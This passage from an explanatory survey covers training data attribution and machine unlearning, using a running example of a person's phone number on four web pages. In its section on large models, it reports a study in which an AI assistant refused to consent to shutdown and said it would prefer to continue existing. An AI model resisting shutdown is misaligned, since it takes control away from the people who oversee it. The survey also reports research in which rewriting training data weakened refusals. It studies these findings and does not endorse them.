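Each factor can shrink the shift in directions where the loss curves upwards, which is one way later texts can weaken the effect of an early page.

These formulas usually assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected for this difference in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. In one experiment with the small language model GPT-2, the correction raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.372 to 0.734. The remaining error grew with the learning rate η and with the number of training steps after the example, so examples seen early in training are the hardest to attribute.

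Datamodels estimate the effect of each training example without using gradients. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its subset. Each example's coefficient is its estimated effect.

This gives another answer for Marta's pages. If every subset includes each page with probability ½, the choir page matters only when the other three are missing. That happens in one subset out of eight, so its coefficient is 1/8. If the probability is p instead, the coefficient is (1 − p)³. As p approaches 1, the subsets approach the full dataset and the coefficient approaches zero, the leave-one-out answer. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, the coefficient is ¼, the Shapley value. The three measures differ because they calculate the page's effect with different amounts of other data present.

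Training enough models for this takes a lot of computation. TRAK (2023) approximates the network by a related logistic regression, where influence estimates are more reliable. It represents each example by its gradient, compressed with a random projection, and averages the results over several models. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) instead trains small add-ons to imitate the effect of training on different subsets, then searches for a few examples that explain the results.

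### Differentiating through the whole run

Researchers use the linear datamodeling score to compare these methods. They draw random subsets that each leave out, say, 1% of the training data, and retrain the model on each subset. For one test example, they then compute the rank correlation between the retrained models' outputs and the outputs the attribution method predicted. The score is this correlation averaged over many test examples. A score of 1 means the method always ranks the retrained models correctly, and guessing gives 0.

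MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the influence function exactly instead of approximating it. It gives every training example a weight wᵢ, where 1 means normal use and 0 means removal, and treats the whole training run as one long formula that turns the weights into an output. The predicted output for other weights is

f̂(w) = f(1, …, 1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂wᵢ

To find the derivatives, the program starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters and works backwards. At each training step, it records how much the weights of the examples in that step contributed, then converts the gradient into one for the parameters before the step. This requires all the intermediate models in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much space. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for robots, explains that the program instead saves some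 of the models and reruns parts of training to rebuild the others.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Earlier methods scored 0.25. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, MAGIC scored 0.97 and earlier methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma result covers only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger dataset Google first trained the model on.

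These scores require fixing all the randomness in training, including the starting parameters and the order of the data. Var[f] is then zero, and the question becomes how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Training must also be smooth, meaning roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the change in the output. Many standard training procedures aren't. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those early steps.

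Explaining each output also requires a separate replay of the training run, which takes three to five times as much compute as training. The replay took about 15 minutes on one chip for the CIFAR-10 classifier. At the same ratio, tracing one answer from a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $300 million to $500 million.

A high score is also weak evidence that a method handles copies well. A random 1% of the data has about a 0.01⁴ chance, or one in 100 million, of containing all four of Marta's pages, so the test would almost never remove them all. MAGIC also adds up each example's separate effect, so even with exact derivatives it would miss the interaction among the four pages.

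### Cheaper replays and higher-order effects

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to explain many outputs. One replay can compute the influence of every training example on a weighted sum of outputs as easily as on a single output. By choosing these sums carefully, they estimated the influences for 500 test images from 50 replays, each paired with an additional forward pass. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, this scored 0.34, better than the 0.22 from using the 50 replays on 50 individual images but well below the 0.91 that MAGIC reached with 500 separate replays. Doubling the number of replays to 100 raised the method's score to 0.45.

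Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, addresses the problem of copies more directly by going beyond the linear approximation. For Marta's pages, let u₁ to u₄ be 0 for a page that stays and 1 for a page that the company removes. If any one page is enough to teach the number, the probability that the model knows it is

f(u) = 1 − u₁u₂u₃u₄

With all four pages in place, the first three derivatives of this formula are zero, so only the fourth-order term reflects the effect of removing all the pages together.

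Gunn's method estimates such higher-order terms. It reruns training, tracks how the parameters respond when all the example weights change together in a random direction, and stores the responses. Someone can later choose an output and a small set of examples to remove, and predict the effect without another training run. Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if training is stable, meaning the higher-order terms shrink fast enough.

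To guarantee an error of at most ε, the method must store roughly 1/ε² models, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 10,000 models for an error of 0.01. Handling copied pages could require many more, because the bound on the variance of a fourth-order term contains a factor of 16⁴, or 65,536, when four pages are removed. So far Gunn has checked the stability assumption only in minimal experiments with microgpt, a very small language model.

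## Attribution in large language models

Replaying a training run for every answer takes too much computation for a large language model, so researchers usually return to the influence function, which needs only the finished model and its training data. In a model with 52 billion parameters, each gradient has 52 billion entries and the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹. The training data may contain hundreds of millions of texts. Researchers therefore have to approximate the Hessian and find an efficient way to compute and compare a gradient for each text.

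### Approximating the Hessian

Koh and Liang's method for avoiding the full Hessian can take thousands of steps per answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a team from Anthropic and the University of Toronto replaced that method with EK-FAC, which splits the Hessian into pieces small enough to invert.

EK-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is what the Hessian would be if the model's outputs changed linearly with the parameters. For a language model, G is the average of uuᵀ, where u is the loss gradient on tokens sampled from the model's predictions. EK-FAC then ignores interactions between layers, leaving one block of G per layer. These blocks are still too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries.

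Most of the saving comes from the structure of a layer's gradient. For one token, the gradient for the weight between input j and output i is aⱼsᵢ, where aⱼ is the value of the input and sᵢ is the gradient at the output. Each entry of the block is therefore an average of products aⱼsᵢaₖsₗ. EK-FAC treats the inputs as independent of the output gradients, and so replaces this average with the average of aⱼaₖ times the average of sᵢsₗ. This reduces the block from 10¹² entries to two tables with a million entries each, and EK-FAC can invert the block by inverting the two tables.

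The independence assumption is crude, and the last step partly corrects for it. The two tables define a set of directions in which the layer's weights can move. The program measures the average squared gradient along each direction and uses that as the curvature, instead of the value the tables imply. To apply the inverse to a gradient v, it rotates v into these directions, divides each entry by the curvature plus the damping constant λ, and rotates the result back:

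(G + λI)⁻¹ v ≈ Q (Λ + λI)⁻¹ Qᵀ v

The columns of Q are the directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the measured curvatures. The program fits Q and Λ once per model, and each new answer then needs only matrix multiplications.

### Searching the training data

The gradients of the training texts take more computation. Computing all of them takes about as much as pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, and a naive search would repeat this for every answer. The Anthropic team tried two ways to reduce the work. One was a keyword filter that kept the 10,000 texts sharing the most distinctive words with the question and answer, but this misses texts related only in meaning. The other was to compress the gradients of hundreds of answers so that they fitted in memory together, then compute each training text's gradient once and compare it with all of them. The team scanned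 at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens this way, or about 5 billion tokens, which is still only a fraction of the corpus.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire pretraining corpus with a method called TrackStar. It shortens each gradient g by multiplying it by a random matrix P that has far fewer rows than columns. With suitable scaling, this roughly preserves the product of any two gradients g and h:

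(Pg) · (Ph) ≈ g · h

The program can store a shortened version of each training gradient, called a projection, once and reuse it for any later question. TrackStar reduced each gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters to 65,536 numbers, but storing these for 365 million passages still took 87 terabytes. Longer projections were still improving accuracy when the researchers reached their memory limit.

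Several software libraries now offer these methods. Kronfluence implements EK-FAC, LogIX and Bergson can store projected gradients, and Bergson's *Trackstar* pipeline runs all the steps of that method with a single command. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that, for each layer, either builds the full gradient or works directly with the inputs and output gradients, whichever takes less computation. It was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it ran on models with up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs. Each of those speed tests scored only 512 training sequences, so they provide little evidence about whether a ranking of a full corpus would be right for models of that size.

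### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

The Anthropic team applied EK-FAC to four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Retraining them to check the estimates would have taken far too much computation, so the team compared the estimates with Bae and colleagues' proximal target, which describes a small edit to the finished model. For five questions on the 810-million-parameter model and for several small networks, EK-FAC matched the target about as well as the slower method did. The team did not run this check on the three larger models, and the comparison did not test whether the proximal target resembles a model trained without the text.

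The best-known finding is that the influential texts changed with model size. In one test, a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little else in common with it. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top text was a passage from a science-fiction novel about a ship's computer whose crew is leaving, and another influential text described a man dying of thirst in a desert. Similar shifts appeared for mathematics, programming and texts in other languages.

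The team found this pattern by reading the top-ranked texts, after setting some aside as spurious. They excluded texts whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens because these usually looked irrelevant, but they did not know whether such cases were errors or real influences. The assistant's answers came from a larger, fine-tuned model, so the results concern how pretraining made such answers possible and do not explain why the finished assistant gave them.

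The influence of any single text was small. An influence of 0.1 means that adding one more copy of the text would raise the probability of the whole answer by about 10%. Values above 0.1 were rare, and no text had an influence above 1 on any of the eight answers the team plotted. The team concluded that these answers came from the combined contributions of many texts.

A training text had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before the phrases related to the answer. If that holds for phone numbers, a page that gives Marta's number before her name would have little influence on the model's answer when someone asks for her number.

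### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the answer

Chang and colleagues tested whether the training text that most influences a model's factual answer is text that states the fact. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For each of 5,415 prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", they ranked every passage in the training data by its influence on the correct answer.

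BM25, a standard keyword search that gives extra weight to rare words and doesn't use the model, placed a passage stating the fact among its top 10 results for 84.5% of the prompts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. TrackStar's figure depends heavily on dividing each gradient by its magnitude. In a simpler version of the method, leaving out this step cut the share from 39.3% to 1.5%, because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked highest.

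The order reversed when the researchers measured how the passages affected the model. Since they couldn't retrain the model from scratch, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. TrackStar's top 10 passages raised it by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83. In a second experiment with sentences from Wikipedia, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90 points, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52.

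Many of the influential passages supported a guess without stating the fact. The model correctly completed a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about comics and games that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded. The passages that stated a fact and those that influenced the answer overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer, but they still differed.

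The one-step test probably favours TrackStar, because the effect of a small training step on an answer is roughly the product of the passage's gradient and the answer's gradient, which is close to what TrackStar computes. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage once more, which can differ from the effect of never having trained on it. As with Marta's pages, a passage that states a fact the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so training on it again changes little.

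### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it to check whether a ranking of training examples predicts what happens when the data changes. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* with four open-weight models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer. They selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and after each change repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

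Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting and upweighting training examples, but neither change worked reliably. The effects were unstable, sometimes went in the wrong direction and did not grow consistently with the weight. Rewriting the responses in the same examples did change how often the model abstained. It abstained more when the new responses were refusals and less when they were answers, and both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

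A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave similar results for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, where higher is safer. Deleting the examples ranked as most responsible for teaching refusal lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random examples instead lowered it to 0.806. When the researchers rewrote the responses in the top-ranked examples to discourage refusal, the score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when they rewrote random examples.

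The ranking found examples that matter to the behaviour, in the sense that changing what they teach changes the model. But it was a poor guide to what the model would do if they were deleted. One likely reason is that, as with Marta's four pages, the remaining 97.5% of the data may still contain plenty of examples that teach the same thing.

Deletion can work when a large, distinct part of the data is bad. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half of the examples were deliberately harmful, such as bad medical advice. Training on such data can also make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the top-ranked ones and fine-tuned again, which substantially lowered the models' "evil" score, as rated by another language model. Training on only the top 10–20%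 often produced a worse model than training on the full dataset. The ranking mainly had to separate two kinds of example here, which is easier than predicting the effect of a small deletion from ordinary data.

### Attribution to concepts, groups and components

An influence function needs an output to explain, and a single answer can be a poor stand-in for a general behaviour. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the answer with a concept. Researchers can often find a direction v in a model's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers) that corresponds to a trait such as malice. If a(x, θ) is the activation at one layer for a prompt x, the quantity to explain becomes

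f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

and the rest of the calculation stays the same. In the filtering experiments above, this worked better than ordinary influence functions.

The same team also tried a simpler score, the product of v with the activations for each training example. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for the influence function, not counting the time needed to prepare the Hessian. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, the simple score gave the best result of any method. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the 5% of conversations it rated safest followed instructions as well as one fine-tuned on all of them, and the model's "evil" score was 0.8 instead of about 2.3. On some of the artificial datasets, though, the simple score failed to identify the harmful examples. Because the simple score can filter well without estimating what the model would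 be like without an example, success at filtering is weak evidence that a method can identify which examples caused a behavior.

Single texts have tiny effects on a model, so another approach is to measure the influence of groups of documents. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026) divides the pretraining corpus Dolma3 into 576 groups by topic and format and uses TrackStar to estimate how much each group supports a model's social reasoning. It checks these estimates with selective unlearning, which alters an existing model without retraining it.

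Components of a model can also be traced to training data. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training texts contributed to these heads in four small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then repeated the stretch of pretraining in which the heads form, removing or duplicating the most influential texts, up to 10% of the total. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files, tables and meaningless strings.

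Removing these texts delayed the induction heads and duplicating the texts made them form sooner, while random changes had a negligible effect. The heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without the influential texts. They began to form even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts, so no small group of texts was necessary. Chen and colleagues also ranked texts for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but only inspected the results and did not retrain those models.

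### How far the methods agree

If several methods picked out the same texts for the same output, one might trust them more. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity judged by a separate model, or shared words.

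Methods from different families produced rankings with little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and text similarity was negligible. Even the influence function and plain gradient similarity ranked the full set of examples very differently. The methods agreed more on a simpler task, predicting which of two random examples another method would rank higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to see which method was right. They warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, which is a serious problem if attribution scores are used as evidence of copying or as a basis for payment.

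The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch and traced whole sentences the models had generated. In a one-step test like that of Chang and colleagues, training on BM25's top passage changed the probability of the sentence by 159% on average, compared with 3.9% for TrackStar's and 1.6% for a random passage. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Berdoz and colleagues left out a correction that TrackStar uses for factual questions. But Chang and colleagues also leave it out for free-form text, which makes up most chatbot answers.

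Their own method trains one copy of the model towards the generated sentence and another away from it, then looks for the training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies. The researchers also tested the method on four sentences by removing the top 20, 50 or 100 texts for each and retraining from scratch. This raised the loss on the sentences more than removing the texts chosen by BM25 or TrackStar. Retraining is the right kind of check, but this one covers four sentences from a model trained on only 2 million tokens.

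### What an attribution score can support

An attribution score helps a person decide which texts to read first. For half of its questions, TrackStar found a passage that states the right fact among 365 million others, which saves a lot of reading. For an engineer looking for Marta's pages, a keyword search for the digits is still the better first step, because it takes less computation and finds more of the pages that state the number. An influence ranking could then find pages that the search misses, such as one that spells the number out in words.

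To name one page as the cause of the answer, the engineer would have to retrain the model without it. If the choir page ranked first, that would be a reason to test it this way, but with four pages the engineer would also have to test removing them in combination. None of the attribution studies above did this for the pretraining of a model with billions of parameters. It may be feasible, since Banaei and colleagues repeated a whole training stage of a 1-billion-parameter model to study membership. MAGIC's accurate predictions so far cover only small models and fine-tuning. Until someone runs such tests at scale, the company can tell Marta which pages contain her number and which ones probably contributed, but not which page caused the model to output it.

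## Exact unlearning

If the company can remove the effect of all four pages, it doesn't need to know which one caused the answer. Exact unlearning is the strictest form of removal. It requires that training on the pages and then removing their effect be as likely to produce any given model as training without them.

### Why the definition compares distributions

Because training is random, exact unlearning doesn't have to produce one particular set of parameters. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) add in *Machine Unlearning* that two models with the same parameters may come from different data. For example, a one-parameter model that learns the mean of its training numbers ends at 2 whether it is trained on 1, 2 and 3 or on just 1 and 3. A developer who ignored a request to delete the number 2 would still have the right parameter. Whether a deletion is exact therefore depends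 on the procedure and can't be determined from the finished model.

If a developer holds every random choice in training fixed, retraining without a given example always produces the same model. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) does this by logging the examples in each batch, the random seeds and the step sizes. To delete an example, the program returns to a model saved before the example first appeared and repeats the rest of the run with a blank text of weight zero in its place. In a further training run of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run of the same kind.

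On a smaller model, Abdullah X also tried two other ways of leaving out the same examples. One shortened the affected batches, and the other regrouped the remaining examples to close the gaps. Both gave different parameters from the version with blanks, although all three used the same retained data. "The model trained without the data" therefore means one particular set of parameters only after someone has specified how to leave the data out.

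### Retraining and its cost

Retraining from scratch without the pages satisfies the definition automatically, but it takes a lot of computation. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) needed 512 high-end chips for three days to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. A company could collect requests and retrain once for all of them, but people would have to wait, and new requests would keep arriving.

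Replaying a logged run means restarting before the first affected example, so it saves only the training done before that point. If m affected examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the program has to repeat about m / (m + 1) of the run on average. That is half the run for one page, 80% for Marta's four pages and 95% for 20 pages.

### Splitting the data into shards

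Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), reduces the computation that exact unlearning requires by limiting how much of the training each example can affect. The developer divides the training data at random into shards, for example 20, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing during training, so an example affects only the model for its own shard. Within a shard, the developer trains on one slice of the data first, then adds the other slices one at a time, saving the model before each addition. The system classifies a new input by a vote among all 20 models.

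When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the shard that holds the example, returns to the model saved before the example's slice was added, and retrains from there without the example. The other 19 models never saw the example, so they don't need retraining. The voting rule must not learn from the training data, or the developer would have to redo it too.

With 20 shards, handling one deletion request takes at most a twentieth of the computation needed for full training. Slicing reduces this by no more than a third on average for a single random request. The last stages of training take longest because they cover nearly the whole shard, and the program has to repeat them after almost every request.

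The savings shrink quickly when there are many requests, because they fall in different shards. One random request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, where S is the number of shards. The expected number of shards that a batch of K requests touches is therefore

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ]

With 20 shards, 20 deletion requests affect an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 13 shards, so the company has to repeat nearly two thirds of the training. Sixty requests affect about 19 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. Marta's four pages alone would affect 3.7 shards on average.

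The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from much less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested it with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On shopping records, it handled 8 requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on pictures of house numbers it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct category was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Each model had only about 64 photographs per category to learn from.

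Starting every model from one already trained on public data nearly closed this gap. In a test with 10 shards and a different set of pictures, top-five accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the deletion guarantee then covers only data added after that initial training, so it doesn't apply to a person's photograph in the public data.

The guarantee also depends on people choosing what to delete without regard to how the models behave. Marta would break this condition if she asked for deletion because the chatbot had given out her number. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that a modified version of the method, which draws the shards independently of one another, can give deletion guarantees for such requests.

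For a language model, the company would have to store 20 models, each trained on only a twentieth of the text, and run them all for every answer. Lizzo and Heck (2026) conclude in *Unlearning in LLMs* that such methods are rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and much more storage.

### Modules that a developer can detach

Newer designs keep one shared model and isolate only the data that someone may want to remove later. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) applies the idea of slices to small trainable add-ons, so the developer can handle a deletion request by switching off certain layers. It assumes deletion requests concern only the fine-tuning data.

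FlexOlmo gives each data owner a separate part of the model. It is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks called experts. Each owner receives the same public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert alongside it on their own data. The final model combines these experts, none of which was trained on another owner's data. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes their expert and its entry in the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news articles but performed about the same on unrelated tasks.

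One optional step slightly weakens the guarantee because it tunes the router on public texts chosen for their resemblance to each owner's private data. Strictly exact removal would require repeating this step, which used up to 5 billion tokens, or skipping it from the start. In a version with four datasets, skipping it lowered the average benchmark score from 47.8 to 46.7. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with twice the compute, but only 46.3 with the same compute and half the data.

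FlexOlmo can switch off an expert, but not a single post within it. If the forum post by Marta's friend was in the collection of Reddit posts, the company would have to drop all of Reddit or retrain that expert on 50 billion tokens without the post.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) isolate single documents instead. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 "sinks". An article's title determines which 100 sinks are active when the model trains on it. A fact that only one article contains tends to be stored in that article's sinks, because training on other articles keeps disturbing it in the shared neurons. To make the model forget the article, the developer stops activating its set of sinks.

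In tests, this came close to retraining. The model lost most of the facts that the retrained model could no longer recall, and it kept facts that several articles contained. But it isn't exact unlearning, because the shared neurons were trained on every article and there is no proof that they kept nothing specific to the deleted one. The sinks also overlap, since each serves about 75,000 articles. When Ghosal and colleagues increased the overlap, they measured slightly more leakage into the shared neurons.

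### Subtracting one user from a merged model

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, get exactness from simple addition. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same starting model θ₀ on each user's data and record the change in the parameters, τ. The merged model adds up the changes for all T users:

θ = θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T

Each change depends only on one user's data, so subtracting it leaves exactly the model that merging the other users' changes would have produced. To save storage, the company stores only the sum of the changes. When a user asks for deletion, the company repeats that user's fine-tuning with the same random seeds on the same kind of hardware and subtracts the result, so it must still have the user's data.

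Adding up many changes can obscure what each one contributed. A model merged from models for 200 invented authors answered questions about those authors no better than the starting model. Kuo and colleagues solve this by drawing a random sign for every parameter before training and letting each user's fine-tuning move the parameter only in that direction. They also store a mask for each user that marks which parameters the user's data changed, and apply it when the model answers that user. This raised the average probability of the correct answers to 99%. Since the signs don't depend on anyone's data, the remaining masks stay valid after a deletion.

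If 500 users leave one after another, ordinary retraining has to process the data of the remaining 499 users, then 498, and so on, for a total of about 125,000 user datasets. Subtraction processes about 500, or 250 times fewer. These experiments used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The method can't remove anything the starting model had already learned.

### Planning before training

All these shortcuts require preparation. Replay needs a log, SISA needs shards and saved models, and merging needs a separate fine-tuning run for each user. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can retrofit these methods to a conventionally trained model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. If Marta's company trained its model in the usual way, its only exact option is to retrain. It could leave her pages out of the next model it was going to train anyway, but they would still affect the old model for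 as long as anyone used it.

The developer also has to guess what people will want to remove. Ghosal and colleagues note that copyright claims might call for grouping texts by publisher or author, while privacy requests may need single documents. They leave open how to handle a request that doesn't match a source defined before training. Marta's request would match four separate web pages, assuming someone could find them all.

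### Choosing what to delete

How well an exact method works depends on the choice of forget set. The set is too small if the company misses the forum post. Including every page that mentions Marta would catch the post, but it could make the set too large by also removing reviews of her choir's concerts.

Often there is no obviously right choice of what data to delete. Bogen and colleagues consider a person who wants their pictures removed from an image generator. The company could delete only photographs of the person alone, or also family photographs, or even those with the person in the background. For the character Spiderman, it could delete the copyrighted images it finds and miss people in Halloween costumes, or even delete everything about comic books and spiders. Each choice gives a different retrained model, so researchers who use retraining as their reference have already chosen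 what to delete, whether or not they discuss it.

### What a retrained model can still produce

Removing even a sensible forget set may not stop a model from producing the content. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures whose creators allow reuse under Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet when Bogen and colleagues entered the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it produced a recognisable image of the character. The training data includes personal photographs that show him, such as some taken at Disney World. Retraining without Disney's own images would in effect produce a model like CommonCanvas, and filtering data before the first training run has the same limitation.

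Text models show the effect too. Some facts in the Wikipedia experiment appeared in only one article, and the model retrained without that article still ranked the correct answer above plausible wrong ones. It could apparently infer these facts from related articles. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many documents the models reproduced almost word for word. FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert reproduced 0.7%. The public model, which had never been trained on these documents, still reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings largely determine what follows.

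### The dispute over the gold standard

Many researchers call retraining the gold standard of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues question that label because retraining targets only information that appears outright in the chosen training examples and guarantees nothing about the model's outputs. Their objection matters most for characters, styles and facts that a model can piece together from other sources, and less for an arbitrary string such as Marta's phone number.

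But the same paper contains a good defence of retraining. If a person objects that a company used their data without consent, removing the data may be enough. The model might still infer things about that person, but this need not be a problem if the inferences rest on data that the company used with proper consent. Retraining addresses the objection directly because the new model is trained without the deleted data, whereas suppressing the outputs would not address it. However, someone who compares the new model with the old one may be able to work out what the company deleted.

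This defence depends on whose consent counts for the data that remains. Visitors to Disney World licensed their photographs, but Disney didn't license the character in them. Marta's friend may similarly have agreed to let the forum post be used without asking Marta about the number in it.

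## Unlearning with a mathematical guarantee of closeness

A company that did not prepare for deletions can remove data exactly only by fully retraining the model. Certified unlearning meets a slightly weaker standard with less computation. The company changes the trained model directly, and a proof shows that the result is statistically close to a retrained model.

### The definition

As before, A is the training procedure, D the training data, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if every set O of possible models satisfies

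Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without F) ∈ O] + δ

and also satisfies the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. In words, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or the reverse, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. At ε = 1, a common choice in experiments, the factor is about 2.7.

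For example, O could contain all the models that a membership test would flag as trained on Marta's choir page. At ε = 1, if the test wrongly flags 1% of retrained models, it can flag at most about 2.7% of unlearned ones. This limit holds for every possible test, but it weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5 the factor is 148, so the limit for the same test is above 100% and no longer constrains it.

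A model's parameters can be very close to those of a retrained model and still reveal that the removed data was used in training. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which each parameter depends on a single training example. Without that example, the parameter stays at exactly zero. If a removal method only shrinks it to 0.0001, anyone who sees the non-zero value knows the example was there. Certified methods therefore add random noise, so that the parameter would not be exactly zero in a retrained model either.

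Many proofs compare the unlearned model with a retrained model put through the same unlearning steps, which is more convenient than comparing it with a plain retrained model. A procedure that overwrote every model with random numbers would satisfy this guarantee perfectly, because the guarantee covers only how similar the two results are. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether the model still performs well. The proof also applies to the procedure, and an outsider can't determine ε from a finished model, although *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes statistical tests that can show that the true ε is larger than a given value.

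### Differential privacy

The definition comes from differential privacy, a standard for keeping individual records confidential. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the same two inequalities hold between models trained on any two datasets that differ in one record. Developers usually achieve this by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding noise at every training step, so no single example can change the model much.

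If the company had trained its model this way, the model would already be close to one trained without the choir page, so the company could meet a request to remove that page's effect without changing the parameters.

The guarantee weakens when several pages have to be removed. Each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε, so for k pages the guarantee goes from ε to kε. With ε = 1 per page, Marta's four pages give ε = 4, a factor of up to 55. To get back to 2.7 for all four together, the company would have to train with ε = ¼ per page, which takes more noise. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that the variance of the noise grows at least as fast as k². Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy even when ε is large.

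Unlearning does not require privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its training examples and gives a new input the label of the most similar one. It is not private, but deleting an example from its list is exact unlearning. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) explains why unlearning can use less noise than privacy requires. Privacy has to hide a record whatever the rest of the data looks like, while an unlearned model only has to resemble a model retrained on one particular retain set.

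### One Newton step and some noise

Guo and colleagues' method removes an example from a linear classifier in one step. Let g be the gradient of the summed loss on the remaining data, measured at the old parameters θ̂, and let H be the Hessian of that loss at the same point. The new parameters are

θ⁻ = θ̂ − H⁻¹ g

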